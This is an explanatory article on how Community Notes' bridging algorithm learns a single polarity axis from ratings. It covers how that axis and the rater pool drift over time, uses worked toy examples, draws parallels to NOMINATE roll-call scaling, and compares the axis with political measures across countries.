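# How the learned axis of disagreement and the rater pool of bridging algorithms change over time

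## How a bridging algorithm learns who disagrees with whom

Bridging algorithms select items that win approval from people who usually disagree, instead of the items with the most approval overall. The best-known one runs Community Notes, a feature of the social network X (formerly Twitter) in which volunteers write short notes on posts they consider misleading. Other volunteers, the raters, mark each note helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. A note becomes visible to all users if enough contributors "from different points of view" find it helpful, as X puts it. According to Social Media Lab's *About the NoteTracker Dashboard*, only 10.9% of about 2.2 million notes were visible in June 2026.

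To apply such a rule, X has to know who disagrees with whom. It has no list of people's opinions, so its algorithm infers the disagreement from their ratings. How the algorithm divides people therefore depends on who is rating and what they are rating.

Twitter launched Community Notes on 25 January 2021 as a pilot called Birdwatch. In *The Making of Community Notes*, an interview with the team that built it, Baxter, Coleman and colleagues recall 500 participants on the first day and between 1,000 and 10,000 for a long time afterwards. The first algorithm for publishing notes had fewer than 20 lines of code and did not use bridging. It required 84% of a note's ratings to be helpful, which favours whichever side rates in greater numbers, and outside researchers soon observed that a coordinated group could exploit it. Poynter (2022) reported on 3 March that Birdwatch had introduced a new algorithm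 that took users' ideology into account.

*Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022), a paper by Twitter staff, describes the new method and reports tests of it on Twitter users who were not contributors. In a December 2021 survey, people who saw a note chosen by the new method were 41% less likely to agree with the misleading post than people who saw no note. For notes chosen by the 84% rule, the figure was 22%. Republicans rated the new method's notes about 10 percentage points more helpful than the alternatives, and Democrats rated them about three points more helpful. The team had used the same survey to choose among candidate algorithms, which biases the results in favor of the one chosen. In the next survey wave, in April 2022, the effect was 26%, but the notes only had to meet a threshold lower than the one for publication.

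Other companies have since adopted the format. Meta's *Community Notes* page, updated in September 2026, describes a feature of the same name on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues (2026) say the model is gaining momentum across platforms.

The idea also applies beyond fact-checking. Wojcik and colleagues quote the white paper that coined the term "bridging-based ranking", which describes ranking that rewards behaviour that "leads to positive interactions across diverse audiences, even when the topic may be divisive". Ovadya and Thorburn generalised the idea in 2023, and *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) reports that people now propose it for recommender systems and governance problems.

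That definition leaves open how to identify which audiences differ. One project used Twitter users' self-reported party and ranked accounts by the likes they received from both parties. Polis, a tool for public consultation, sorts participants into clusters and promotes statements that all the clusters accept. Birdwatch's method places everyone on a continuous line instead of using party labels or clusters.

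### The model

Picture a table with a row for every rater and a column for every note. Nearly all the cells are empty: in the first 45 weeks of the pilot the average note had 10 ratings, and the average rater had given 21. Matrix factorization explains the filled cells of such a table by giving each rater and each note a few numbers. In Community Notes each gets two, an intercept and a factor, and the model predicts a rating as follows:

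predicted rating = global mean + rater intercept + note intercept + (rater factor × note factor)

A helpful rating counts as 1, somewhat helpful as 0.5 and not helpful as 0. (The 2022 paper defined only the values 1 and 0. The middle option arrived during the pilot, and it hardly matters in practice: Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, counted 3.0% of ratings as somewhat helpful, against 59.5% helpful and 37.5% not helpful.)

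The global mean represents how generous the whole pool is. The rater intercept represents one person's leniency, since some people mark almost everything helpful. The product of the rater's factor and the note's factor represents the effect of viewpoint. It raises the predicted rating when the two factors are on the same side of zero and lowers it when they are on opposite sides, and the effect grows as either factor gets further from zero. The note intercept is the part of a note's approval that the other terms don't explain, and the publication rule uses it as a measure of helpfulness across viewpoints.

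A computer finds these numbers by trial and correction. Andreou and Sirivianos reran the published model on the public data, starting the intercepts at zero and the factors at small random values. Their program compared predicted with actual ratings, adjusted every number in the direction that reduced the error, and repeated this 300 times. This moves raters' factors closer together if they judge the same notes alike and further apart if they judge them differently. The whole procedure took about three hours on a single graphics processor for 212.9 million ratings, so outsiders can check X's work, as several have done.

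The resulting line is the polarity axis, which the algorithm learns without any political information. *Rescuing Counterspeech* (Peng and Grimmelmann, 2024) describes the learned viewpoints as the characteristics that best explain the variation in how people vote. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that the axis is close to left and right in the United States, but this result is specific to particular raters and notes. The direction of the axis is arbitrary, because reversing the sign of every rater and note factor together leaves every prediction the same.

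### Why the penalties are unequal

With so few ratings per note, the model could easily fit noise. A note with a handful of ratings might get extreme values that explain those ratings perfectly and predict the next one badly. Regularisation is the standard remedy: the fit pays a price for every number that moves away from zero, so a number grows only if the ratings give it enough reason to. In Community Notes the fit minimises this total:

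squared prediction errors + 0.15 × (squared intercepts) + 0.03 × (squared factors)

The heavier penalty applies to the global mean as well as the other intercepts. The penalty on each note or rater is fixed, while errors add up with every rating, so notes and raters with few ratings stay closer to zero than those with many.

Wojcik and colleagues set the penalty on intercepts at five times the penalty on factors because they cared more about keeping bad notes out than about letting every good one through. A poor note in public view would damage both the community and the company's reputation. When the ratings could mean either that a note is helpful or that it pleases one side, the model favors the second explanation because it incurs a smaller penalty, so a note earns a high intercept only when viewpoint cannot account for its support.

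The choice affects the results. On a plot of the pilot's notes, with the factor on the horizontal axis and the intercept on the vertical axis, the points form a diamond. Polarised notes spread out to the left and right at middling intercepts, and the best and worst notes sit near the centre line. Baxter, who led the machine-learning work, said in the interview that the algorithm imposes this shape, and that different regularisation might have given a curved diamond or a star. He expected most notes to lack cross-viewpoint agreement under any version.

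### One note, four raters

Suppose earlier ratings have put Ann and Ben at +0.8 on the axis and Carl and Dora at −0.8, and the model predicts a rating of 0.5 from each of them before it takes the note into account. (The real system adjusts raters and notes together, but one note barely changes the position of a rater who has rated dozens.) A helpful rating is then 0.5 above the prediction, and an unhelpful one is 0.5 below it.

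With two raters on each side of zero, all at the same distance from it, the note intercept and note factor can be calculated separately. The note intercept is the sum of the four deviations divided by 4.15, which is the number of ratings plus the penalty of 0.15. The note factor is the sum of the deviations, each multiplied by its rater's factor, divided by 2.59, which is the sum of the squared rater factors plus the penalty of 0.03.

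If all four find the note helpful, the deviations add up to 2 and the intercept is 0.48. The factor is zero because the contributions from the two sides cancel. If Ann and Ben find it helpful and Carl and Dora do not, the deviations add up to zero, so the intercept is zero. The model then represents the split only through the factor, which is 0.62.

| Ratings | Share helpful | Note intercept | Note factor |
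|---|---|---|---|
| All four helpful | 100% | 0.48 | 0.00 |
| Ann and Ben helpful, Carl and Dora not | 50% | 0.00 | 0.62 |
| Ann, Ben and Carl helpful, Dora not | 75% | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| Ann and Ben helpful, Carl and Dora absent | 100% | 0.12 | 0.47 |

The last row shows the effect of the unequal penalties. Ann and Ben are unanimous, which the old 84% rule would have counted as full support. But they sit at the same spot on the axis, so a high intercept and a high factor would predict their ratings equally well, and the ratings cannot show whether the note is good or just suits their views. Because the intercept is penalised more heavily, the model attributes their support mostly to the factor. With a penalty of 0.15 on both, the intercept would have been 0.29. With the unequal penalties, even a thousand more enthusiastic raters at Ann and Ben's position would leave it at 0.12. Raters on one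 side therefore cannot get a note over the threshold by numbers alone, as long as the axis places them on the same side.

### From score to publication

Wojcik and colleagues set the threshold for publication at a note intercept of 0.40. Notes at −0.08 or below counted as not helpful, and those in between needed more ratings. Their paper put no separate limit on the factor. In the pipeline that Andreou and Sirivianos describe from X's 2026 documentation and code, the base rule requires an intercept of at least 0.40 and a factor between −0.5 and 0.5. In the example, only the note that all four raters liked would pass. X now also runs additional models for particular groups and topics, each with a single factor, sets minimum counts of helpful ratings, and applies filters based on the reasons that raters tick.

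Before fitting the model, the algorithm drops notes with fewer than 5 ratings and raters with fewer than 10. These thresholds date from 2022, and both recent refits use them. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti explicitly describe them as X's own protocol. Of the 1.1 million users who had enrolled by March 2025, 28.9% had rated fewer than ten notes, too few to be included.

Another filter has a larger effect on the rater pool, meaning all the raters whose ratings enter the calculation at a given time. After a first fit, the 2022 system gave each note a provisional label and checked how often each rater had matched those labels. The check counted only ratings that were among a note's first five and made within its first 48 hours, so that raters could not score well by copying a known verdict. The system removed raters who matched less than 66% of the time, as well as note authors with a poor record, for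 instance those with fewer than five provisionally helpful notes for each unhelpful one. This filter removed roughly half of the raters and half of the ratings, and the system then ran the model again on the rest. The aim was to keep careless raters from influencing the scores, but the filter also removed raters who often disagreed with the provisional labels for good reasons. Andreou and Sirivianos still list rater-helpfulness filtering as part of the pipeline in 2026.

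Refits suggest that the base model still predicts much of what X publishes, despite the many additions. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti used their own estimates of the note intercepts to predict which notes X had given helpful status, and reached an AUC of 0.92. (AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen published note scores above a randomly chosen unpublished one; 0.5 is guessing.) Andreou and Sirivianos, using an earlier one-dimensional fit, got 0.993 for telling published notes from rejected ones and 0.880 for telling published notes from all others. The second figure is lower because it includes the undecided notes, which are by far the largest group and the hardest to classify. A refit approximates X's system well on clear cases but less closely near the threshold.

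### Why there is only one axis

The factor for each rater and note could consist of several numbers, which would let the model represent several separate kinds of disagreement. Wojcik and colleagues chose one number "to avoid overfitting on our small dataset". When they tried a second, the error in predicting ratings kept out of the fit fell from 0.076 to 0.073. They judged that improvement too small to justify a model that was harder to interpret and replicate, but wrote that they expected to add dimensions as the contributor base grew.

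That dataset held 124,241 ratings from 3,261 raters. The 2026 refit used about 1,700 times as many ratings, from more than a million raters, but X's implementation still has one dimension. X still gives the same explanation and expects to add more later. A small dataset can no longer be the reason for using only one, though ease of interpretation might be. Andreou and Sirivianos point out that the number of dimensions in a bridging system determines how many kinds of disagreement the publication rule can take into account, whereas in a film recommender it is a tuning parameter, and a poor setting reduces accuracy somewhat.

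### Three things that can change

X reruns the fit as ratings come in, so a note's status can change after it first appears. A rolling consensus is a verdict that a system recalculates with each new batch of ratings, with no closing date. Community Notes works this way only for a note's first two weeks, after which the note's status locks, according to X's public documentation. X keeps rerunning the fit and scores newer notes on whatever axis the latest run produces. The inputs to the fit can change in three ways that are easy to confuse.

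The pool of raters can change as people join, leave, or start rating more or less often. If Carl and Dora stop rating, the score of the note that all four would have liked falls from 0.48 to 0.12, even though nobody has changed their mind.

The notes that people rate can change too. Raters mostly come across notes while browsing X, and Wojcik and colleagues found that people who follow an account are much more likely to rate notes on its posts. What gets rated therefore depends on the news and on raters' habits. By March 2025, political content drew 76.6% of all ratings in Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's data, so politics strongly influences what the axis represents. If another subject dominated for a year, the same raters could produce a different axis.

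Finally, opinions can regroup. Two views that used to go together may stop being correlated, or former opponents may become allies. Suppose a new issue puts Ann and Carl on one side and Ben and Dora on the other. On the old axis, their ratings of a note about it cancel in both calculations, so the note gets an intercept of zero and a factor of zero. It looks like a note that nobody feels strongly about, even though it has split the group evenly. If enough such notes arrive, the fit may turn the axis towards the new division, and the axis then captures less of the old one.

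Pool drift is change over time in who rates and how much each person rates. Axis drift is change over time in what the polarity axis stands for, and it can come from new raters, new topics or new alliances. Pool drift can cause axis drift, but it doesn't have to. Ten thousand newcomers who split along the existing line would change the balance of raters along the axis but not what it stands for. The axis can also drift while the pool stays the same, as it would with Ann, Ben, Carl and Dora. If Ann's factor falls from 0.8 to 0.3 in a year, that alone doesn't show whether she moved towards the middle or the axis changed.

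## What the mathematics predicts when raters or topics change

The model can lower Ann's factor in several ways even if her opinions don't change. All of them can be derived from the equation for a predicted rating and the two penalties, without any data.

### Why positions from two dates do not compare directly

A rater's factor enters the prediction only when it is multiplied by a note's factor. Changing the factors without changing these products does not affect the predictions, so the ratings provide no basis for choosing one set of factors over another.

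The simplest case is the axis's arbitrary sign. In *Auditing the Auditors* (2026), Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues refitted X's model week by week and, after each fit, chose the sign that gave most raters negative factors. This keeps the sign consistent as long as the same camp stays in the majority. If that camp shrinks from 52% of the pool to 48%, every rater's sign flips, and Ann moves to the other side of zero even though her opinions haven't changed.

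The scale of the factors is arbitrary too. Doubling every rater factor and halving every note factor changes no prediction, so only the penalty determines the scale. Both kinds of factor carry the same penalty of 0.03, and the total penalty is smallest when the sum of the squared rater factors equals the sum of the squared note factors. The scale therefore depends on the number of notes per rater. If the number of notes doubles while the rater pool and the strength of disagreement stay the same, all rater factors grow by about 19% (they are multiplied by the fourth root of 2) and all note factors shrink by about 16%. A note factor of 0.55 would drop to 0.46, within the limit of 0.5 in X's publication rule.

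In practice, growth alone may have had little effect on the scale, since the filtered pilot data had 2.17 notes per rater and the June 2026 refit by Andreou and Sirivianos had 2.19. But the scale also depends on how divisive the notes are. If the typical gap between the camps' ratings doubles, all factors grow by 41%, and every rater looks more extreme.

The position of zero matters more, because it affects the note intercept. Suppose every rater slides along the axis by the same amount c, and each note's intercept changes to compensate:

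(rater factor + c) × note factor + (note intercept − c × note factor) = rater factor × note factor + note intercept

The predictions stay the same, but the note intercepts, which decide publication, change. For a note with a factor of 0.6, a slide of 0.2 changes the intercept by 0.12. Alimohammadi and colleagues proved that a one-axis fit recovers each note's true helpfulness as the numbers of raters and notes grow, but their proof requires knowing the raters' average position. It also assumes that people rate honestly and that ratings are missing purely at random. On X, nobody knows the raters' average position, and raters mostly choose what they rate.

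In a model with two axes, each rater and note is a point on a map, and rotating the whole map also leaves every prediction unchanged. Andreou and Sirivianos fitted such a model and rotated their map so that the first axis carried as much of the variation in note factors as possible. When they resampled their notes at random 400 times, that axis moved by only 0.14 degrees, so the rule is stable for one snapshot. It is less reliable over several years because it ranks axes by how much variation they carry, and the axes can swap places if one subject grows at the expense of another. After a swap, the "first axis" would represent a different disagreement than it did in the earlier year.

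People who rated at both dates can help show whether the axis changed or people moved along it. If the axis still stands for the same thing, their new positions are a straight-line function of their old ones, with the same slope and offset for everyone. If one person departs from that line while the others stay on it, that person has probably moved. If everyone scatters, the axis has changed its meaning. Shared notes can serve the same purpose, but without shared raters or shared notes, the two sets of positions can't be compared because their units are unknown. Even with shared raters, a drift of the whole group in one direction looks the same as a new zero point.

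### A toy pool with two disagreements

The effects of a changing rater pool are easier to follow in a toy example small enough to calculate by hand, though its scores are not on X's scale. In it, 80 raters all rate the same 100 notes. Half belong to one party (x = +1) and half to the other (x = −1). The raters also differ on whether they trust official bodies such as health agencies (z = +1 if they do, z = −1 if they don't). Trust is unrelated to party, so each of the four combinations has 20 raters.

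Of the notes, 80 divide people by party and 20 divide them by trust:

rating of a party note = 0.5 ± 0.4x

rating of a trust note = 0.5 ± 0.4z

Half the notes of each kind have a plus sign and half have a minus sign. A trust note that quotes a health agency might get 0.9 from every trusting rater and 0.1 from every sceptic, and one that criticises the agency would get the reverse.

A single axis can capture only one of the two disagreements, and the fit reduces error most by capturing party. Each note's ratings have a variance of 0.4², or 0.16. The 80 party notes contribute 80 × 0.16 = 12.8 to the total and the 20 trust notes contribute 20 × 0.16 = 3.2, so a party axis accounts for 80% of the variation.

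Every note averages 0.5, so every note intercept is zero. The party notes have factors well away from zero, which correctly marks them as divisive. The trust notes also have factors of zero, so they wrongly appear not to divide raters, like the note that split Ann and Carl from Ben and Dora. This does little harm to the publication decision, since a note that half the raters reject would not be published anyway.

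Suppose the pool changes until 85% of raters are trusting, which is 68 of the 80, with 34 in each party. This can happen purely through people joining and leaving, without anyone changing their mind. The trust notes that please these raters now average 0.85 × 0.9 + 0.15 × 0.1 = 0.78 in both parties. Their intercept rises from zero to 0.28, which is 70% of the 0.40 that a note would get if everyone rated it 0.9. The notes that please the sceptics average 0.22, and their intercept falls to −0.28. The ten notes that please trusting raters therefore look like cross-party consensus, and the ten that please sceptics look like cross-party failures.

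Both parties approve of the ten successful notes. But trust, rather than party, divides people on these notes, so approval from both parties doesn't show whether the two camps on trust agree.

The skew also makes the division harder to learn. The average of z in the pool is now 0.7, and the variance of a trust note's ratings falls to 1 − 0.7² = 0.51 of its former value, because most raters now agree. To replace party as the axis, trust notes must contribute more variance than the 80 party notes, which takes at least 81 trust notes in the balanced pool and 157 in the skewed one.

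| Share of trusting raters | Average rating of the notes they like | Intercept of those notes | Trust notes at which the axis switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.00 | 80 |
| 70% | 0.66 | 0.16 | 95 |
| 85% | 0.78 | 0.28 | 157 |
| 95% | 0.86 | 0.36 | 421 |

As the pool becomes more one-sided on trust, the majority's notes look more like consensus, and it takes more notes for the axis to pick up the disagreement. A test for a missing axis also becomes weaker, because a second axis would explain the remaining 20% of the variation in the balanced pool but only 11% when the majority is 85% of the pool.

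Filtering the raters can complete the process. Suppose an intercept of 0.28 is enough for a provisional verdict in the toy model, and apply the 66% threshold of the 2022 filter without its timing rules. The party notes have intercepts of zero and get no verdict, so only the trust notes count. The 12 sceptics disagree with all 20 verdicts, so the filter removes them. In the second fit, the ten successful notes average 0.9, and with no sceptics left, no number of trust notes could turn trust into an axis. The sceptics would pass the filter if, alongside the 20 trust notes, they rated at least 39 uncontroversial notes on which they voted with everyone else.

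### Why a shortage of one party does less damage

If the pool is instead balanced on trust but 85% of raters belong to one party, the party notes that please the majority also average 0.78, but here the learned axis can account for most of the imbalance.

If the zero point lies halfway between the parties, the factors fully account for the ratings of party notes and the intercepts stay at zero. If it lies at the average rater's position, the majority's notes get an intercept of 0.28 and the minority's notes get −0.28. Both versions predict the same ratings, so the penalties determine which one the model fits. The penalty on intercepts is five times the penalty on factors, which pulls the zero point towards the halfway position.

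Zero doesn't move all the way, because moving it away from the majority gives 68 raters larger factors, which are also penalized. With 80 raters and X's penalties, the majority's party notes get an intercept of about 0.10. With equal penalties on factors and intercepts, it would be about 0.22. So the unequal penalties that Wojcik and colleagues chose to keep poor notes out also protect against a partisan imbalance among the raters.

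This is only a tendency. With 320 raters for the same notes, the intercept would be about 0.16 instead of 0.10, because the penalty applies to more rater factors. The protection fails altogether if the imbalance is large enough. With 75 of the 80 raters in one party, the party notes have so little variance left that the 20 trust notes outweigh them. Trust becomes the axis, and the dominant party's notes, which average 0.85, get an intercept of 0.35 with no correction for party.

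Bridging thus corrects an unbalanced pool only along the axes it has learned. On every other question, the note intercept works like a head count. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) similarly observe in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* that the model gives all raters equal influence once it has accounted for ideology. They write about careless and manipulative raters, but the same equality applies to raters in any large group.

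For this reason, counting the Democrats and Republicans among the raters is a poor check on the system. The model handles party imbalance better than any other kind. A pool with equal numbers from each party could still be 85% trusting, 85% urban or 85% under forty, and the model would then report agreement on notes that divide people along those lines.

### When the disagreements overlap

In the toy example, the axis switches abruptly from party to trust because the two are unrelated. Real opinions are usually correlated. Suppose 60 of the 80 raters hold the view on trust that is usual in their party and 20 do not, so party and trust have a correlation of 0.5. The best single axis is then a blend of the two.

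With 80 party notes and 20 trust notes, the raters' positions correlate at 0.99 with party and 0.60 with trust. With 80 of each, both correlations are 0.87. The axis turns gradually as the topics change, with no break that would alert anyone.

The people who move most are those who differ from their party. Suppose Ann is one of them. With 20 trust notes, she is 74% as far from zero as a fellow party member who holds the usual view. With 47 she is 37% as far, and with 80 she is exactly at zero. If people simply began writing more notes about trust, her score relative to her fellow party members would fall by about as much as a drop from 0.8 to 0.3. She would seem to have become a moderate, although her ratings of party notes would be as partisan as ever.

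When the model places Ann near the centre, her approval of a party note is weaker evidence that the note has one-sided support. A real division between her and the other party remains, but the axis now understates it.

A change in raters' alliances has a similar effect, even if the notes stay the same. If the 20 dissenters adopted their party's usual view on trust, party and trust would divide the raters identically, and one axis would capture both perfectly. If more people broke with their party, the overlap would shrink and the trust notes would drift back towards zero, where they looked mediocre in the original example. The fitted axis alone would not show whether the topics or the alliances had changed.

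### Why old ratings slow the axis down

Wojcik and colleagues fitted their model to all observed ratings, without giving older ratings less weight. A fit of this kind reacts slowly to new topics. Suppose the toy example is scaled up to 8,000 party notes and 2,000 trust notes, with a balanced pool and party unrelated to trust, and every new note from now on is about trust, at 1,000 a month. Party remains the learned axis for six months. If 85% of the raters on the new notes are trusting, it remains the axis for nearly 12 months, because each new note then adds only 0.51 times as much variance as an old one. A fit to the latest month alone would switch immediately. The delay is proportional to the number of old notes, so it would be ten times as long with ten times as many old notes and the same rate of new ones.

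Some of this inertia is useful. One month of unusual news shouldn't redefine who disagrees with whom, and a platform that changed its axis every month would be hard to audit. But a changing pool affects the scores of new notes faster than it affects the axis. Raters who left years ago still help determine the axis through their old ratings, but they don't rate today's notes. A new note is therefore scored by the present pool on an axis that largely reflects a past one. When the pool becomes lopsided on a new question, the scores change at once, and the change in the axis that might correct them comes much later, if at all.

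The fit also gives each rater one position that does not change over time. Suppose a woman rates 300 party notes as a loyal supporter of one party, then changes sides and rates 100 more. Apart from the small penalty, her factor is an average over all her ratings, in which divisive notes count for more. It comes out at (300 − 100) / 400, or half of her original position. The model therefore places her between the centre and the party she has left, although she was never a moderate. She would have to rate another 200 notes for her new party to reach zero.

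The same averaging affects historical reconstructions. Alimohammadi and colleagues estimated weekly factors from all ratings up to each week, so a rater's December factor still reflects their June ratings. A sudden change in behaviour therefore looks gradual, especially for raters with a long record. In a test of an alternative algorithm, they also started each weekly fit from the previous week's result, which keeps the estimates steady but can make them even slower to change. When two divisions explain the ratings almost equally well, turning the axis from one to the other barely reduces the error, so a program that starts from the old axis may stop before the axis has turned.

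### Raters who anticipate the verdict

So far the raters have reported what they think. Since September 2022, X has tied the right to write notes to how often a contributor's ratings match the eventual verdicts, which gives people a reason to guess the verdict. Alimohammadi and colleagues model this as a compromise:

reported rating = ρ × own view + (1 − ρ) × expected verdict

A rater with ρ = 1 is fully honest. The model assumes that ρ is lower on more controversial notes, where people feel more pressure to conform.

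In the toy model with 85% trusting raters, party notes get no verdict, so I assume that people conform only on trust notes, with ρ = 0.5, and that they expect the current average of 0.78. A sceptic who would have given a popular trust note 0.1 now gives it 0.44, and a trusting rater gives it 0.84 instead of 0.9. The average is still 0.78, so the note's score hardly changes and its verdict stays the same. But the gap between the camps' ratings has halved, so their disagreement is harder to see. This cuts the variance to a quarter, and it would now take about 627 trust notes instead of 157 for trust to become the axis.

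More generally, Alimohammadi and colleagues show that a conforming rater's estimated position is a weighted average of the true position and a constant on the majority's side. The weight on the true position falls as people rate more controversial notes. If the weight is 0.8 and the constant is 0.5, a minority member at −0.10 is estimated at +0.02 and appears to belong to the majority. Minority members near the centre cross over first, so the minority looks smaller than it is. The derivation treats the true note factors as known, which no real fit can do, and they say that errors in these factors could make the distortion worse. They also prove that conformity biases the estimated helpfulness of at least some notes, however many ratings are collected.

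A drift towards the majority therefore has at least three possible causes: people changed their minds, the axis turned, or people stopped reporting their disagreement. Analysts cannot distinguish between these causes using the factors alone.

### What political scientists learned from roll calls

Political scientists met these problems decades earlier with NOMINATE, a method Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal developed in the 1980s. It places members of the US Congress on a line, or on a map with two axes, using only their recorded votes. The problem has the same form as in Community Notes, with legislators as the raters and roll calls as the notes. A separate fit for each Congress would have its own direction, scale and zero point, so a score of 0.4 in 1960 couldn't be compared directly with 0.4 in 2000.

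Legislators who serve in several terms provide the link. A senator who stays for 20 years serves with both earlier and later colleagues, which puts all of them on one scale. This requires an assumption about how the senator's views change. In the simplest version they stay constant, and a later version of NOMINATE lets each legislator's position move along a straight line over a career.

Andrew Martin and Kevin Quinn's 2002 model of the US Supreme Court lets positions change more freely. Each justice has a separate position for every term, which is assumed to be likely to fall near their position in the previous term. A justice can move a long way over a career, but the model estimates a sudden jump only if the votes provide strong evidence for it. This is called a dynamic ideal-point model, where a person's "ideal point" is their position. It would show how the position of the woman who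 changed sides moved over time, instead of giving her one misleading average. Without a further assumption about what stayed the same, it still cannot distinguish a shift of the whole court from a change in the cases it hears.

Congress and the Supreme Court are also the easy case, because their members vote on most of what comes up and many serve for years. Community Notes raters come and go, and each sees a tiny, self-chosen fraction of the notes. The pool is so large that far more people could link one year to the next, but only those who stayed can do so, and they may differ from those who left.

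Even when a scale is well linked, what it measures remains uncertain. LegBranch's *Polarization is an output of our process* criticises reading NOMINATE scores as ideology. Parties also fight over patronage or frame votes for tactical advantage, and NOMINATE treats all these votes alike. The article quotes the political scientist Frances Lee, who argues that such methods "cannot distinguish between partisan and ideological conflict". A bridging axis has the same limitation. It shows which raters tend to disagree with each other, but not whether they rejected a note because it is wrong or because it embarrasses their side.

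Aldrich, Montgomery and Sparks (2014), in *Polarization and Ideology*, found in simulations that party polarization produced misleading evidence that legislators disagree along few axes. They simulated legislators, varied the number and distribution of their preferences, and scaled the resulting votes as if they came from a real legislature. One axis describes voting in the modern Congress remarkably well, but rising polarization may have made its politics look simpler than it is.

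The toy reproduces the effect. Return to the balanced pool with party and trust unrelated, and suppose that party loyalty starts to colour the ratings of trust notes, so that half of each reaction follows party and half follows trust:

rating of a trust note = 0.5 ± (0.2x + 0.2z)

The best single axis now accounts for 95% of the variation, up from 80%. A researcher would see an almost perfect one-dimensional fit, even though the raters still hold the same two independent opinions.

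Pooling subjects can also make disagreement look simpler. *The Dimensionality of Congressional Voting Reconsidered* examined votes from 1955 to 2008 at the level of single bills and of whole policy areas. Complex voting patterns were normal within individual bills, and the liberal–conservative dimension became more dominant as votes were aggregated further. Community Notes' base model pools all subjects in one fit, so it can miss a division that matters a great deal for a few kinds of note, just as the 80 party notes hide the division over trust.

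Andreou and Sirivianos write that a bridging system that fixes the number of axes at one runs the same risk and cannot detect it from its own output. They have since found a second axis in the full public data. The pilot's test, in which a second factor barely reduced the held-out error, was weak evidence that raters disagreed about only one thing. It showed that one axis was nearly enough to predict that pool's ratings of those notes, but a strongly partisan pool would have given the same result whatever else its members disagreed about.

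Fitting the model to one party at a time can reveal disagreements that the party split hides. In the toy example, the 40 raters in a single party agree on every party note, so those notes contribute no variance. They disagree only about trust, which becomes the first axis even with just 20 notes.

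## What the learned axis measures

People often describe the polarity axis of Community Notes as American partisanship, with Democrats at one end and Republicans at the other. Researchers have tested this description in two ways. Some compared positions on the axis with political information from outside the system, such as which politicians an account follows. Others refitted the model with more axes to see whether it then predicted ratings better. The comparison can show what the axis resembles but not whether one axis is enough, which only a refit can show. In the toy pool, for example, the axis matched party perfectly but left out trust.

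### Party in the pilot

The description goes back to the American pilot of Birdwatch, where Jennifer Allen, Cameron Martel and David Rand studied how participants treated notes from their own side and from the other. MIT Sloan's *New research highlights how Twitter is working to reduce spread of misinformation* (2022) gives their main figures. Democrats rated notes by fellow Democrats helpful 83.1% of the time and notes by Republicans 43.3% of the time. Republicans rated notes by fellow Republicans helpful 87.1% of the time and notes by Democrats 25.9% of the time. Democrats were also three times as likely to fact-check a Republican's tweet as a Democrat's, and Republicans were 1.5 times as likely to fact-check a Democrat's tweet as a Republican's.

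Gaps of 40 and 61 percentage points are so large that a model that can learn only one disagreement would almost certainly learn party. But Allen, Martel and Rand sorted participants by party before counting, so we can't tell from their figures what else divided them. They also had professional fact-checkers review 57 of the tweets that participants had flagged as misleading, and at least one fact-checker agreed on 86% of them. So people can choose which tweets to flag for partisan reasons and still be right that those tweets are misleading.

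The study covered about 5,000 notes from one country. X opened the programme to the rest of the world in 2023, and most of the ratings in today's data were made after that.

### Left and right in the United States

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti published a much larger comparison in *Science Advances* in 2026. They fitted one axis to all the public data up to 1 March 2025, which included almost 1.9 million notes and 135 million ratings. To measure political position independently of those ratings, they used the legislators that people follow on X. Someone who follows one left-wing legislator tends to follow others, so accounts that follow similar sets of legislators probably have similar politics. Correspondence analysis turns these follows into a map on which legislators and their followers are close together if they share many connections. In the United States, it placed 10.9 million accounts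 on the map.

The directions on such a map have no names, so Bouchaud and Ramaciotti named them using the Global Party Survey, in which experts place political parties on a set of scales. They used its left–right scale and its populist rhetoric scale, which they call the anti-elite scale because it captures criticism of elites and institutions.

X doesn't link contributors to their public accounts, so nobody outside the company can use those accounts to look up a rater's politics. The study therefore used an indirect test, comparing each note's factor with the politics of the account whose post the note was attached to. Left-leaning raters tend to like notes that correct right-leaning posts, so if the axis is political, notes on right-leaning and left-leaning posts should fall on opposite sides of zero.

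Among notes on posts by members of Congress, 95.0% of those on Republicans' posts had negative factors, and 94.6% of those on Democrats' posts had positive ones. Other accounts are less predictable. Across the US accounts, left–right position predicted the sign of the notes' factors with an AUC of 0.822. This means that if notes on one account's posts mostly have negative factors and notes on another's mostly have positive ones, the left–right scale puts the two accounts in the right order about 82% of the time.

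Another check compared raters' positions on the axis with the political bias of the news outlets they cited in their own notes. The model does not use a note's author or sources. For 109 US outlets, the average position of the contributors who cited an outlet had a correlation of 0.744 with the outlet's political bias as rated by the company Ad Fontes Media. This is strong evidence that the axis is related to politics.

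Still, the comparison of accounts probably makes the axis look somewhat more political than it is. It covers only accounts that follow at least three legislators, which account for at most 462,000 notes across the study's 13 countries, less than a third of the notes in the fit. It also leaves out posts that their authors had deleted by the time of collection, which were 33.4% of the posts with a published note but only 15.1% of the others. Published notes tend to be near zero on the axis, where the sign of the factor means little, so polarised cases are overrepresented among the remaining posts.

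The American figure also doesn't distinguish partisanship from other differences between the parties. The left–right scale, the anti-elite scale, both together and the main direction of the follower map all gave exactly 0.822, probably because the experts' scores for two parties give only two reference points, and any scale drawn through two points is the same line, perhaps stretched or reversed. So in the United States, the axis resembles whatever separates people who follow Democrats from people who follow Republicans, including any difference in how much they trust institutions.

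### The same axis in other countries

Countries with more parties allow a finer test. The table gives the AUC for predicting which side of the axis an account's notes fall on. The main national divide is the direction that best explains which legislators people in a country follow, whatever that direction represents.

| Country | Main national divide | Left–right | Anti-elite | Left–right and anti-elite together |
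|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | 0.863 | 0.682 | 0.860 | 0.863 |
| Australia | 0.825 | 0.809 | 0.806 | 0.824 |
| Brazil | 0.831 | 0.726 | 0.552 | 0.767 |
| Canada | 0.836 | 0.839 | 0.832 | 0.842 |
| France | 0.775 | 0.787 | 0.589 | 0.816 |
| Germany | 0.840 | 0.817 | 0.772 | 0.852 |
| Israel | 0.729 | 0.624 | 0.719 | 0.718 |
| Japan | 0.731 | 0.760 | 0.715 | 0.757 |
| Mexico | 0.818 | 0.758 | 0.814 | 0.822 |
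| Poland | 0.850 | 0.838 | 0.846 | 0.850 |
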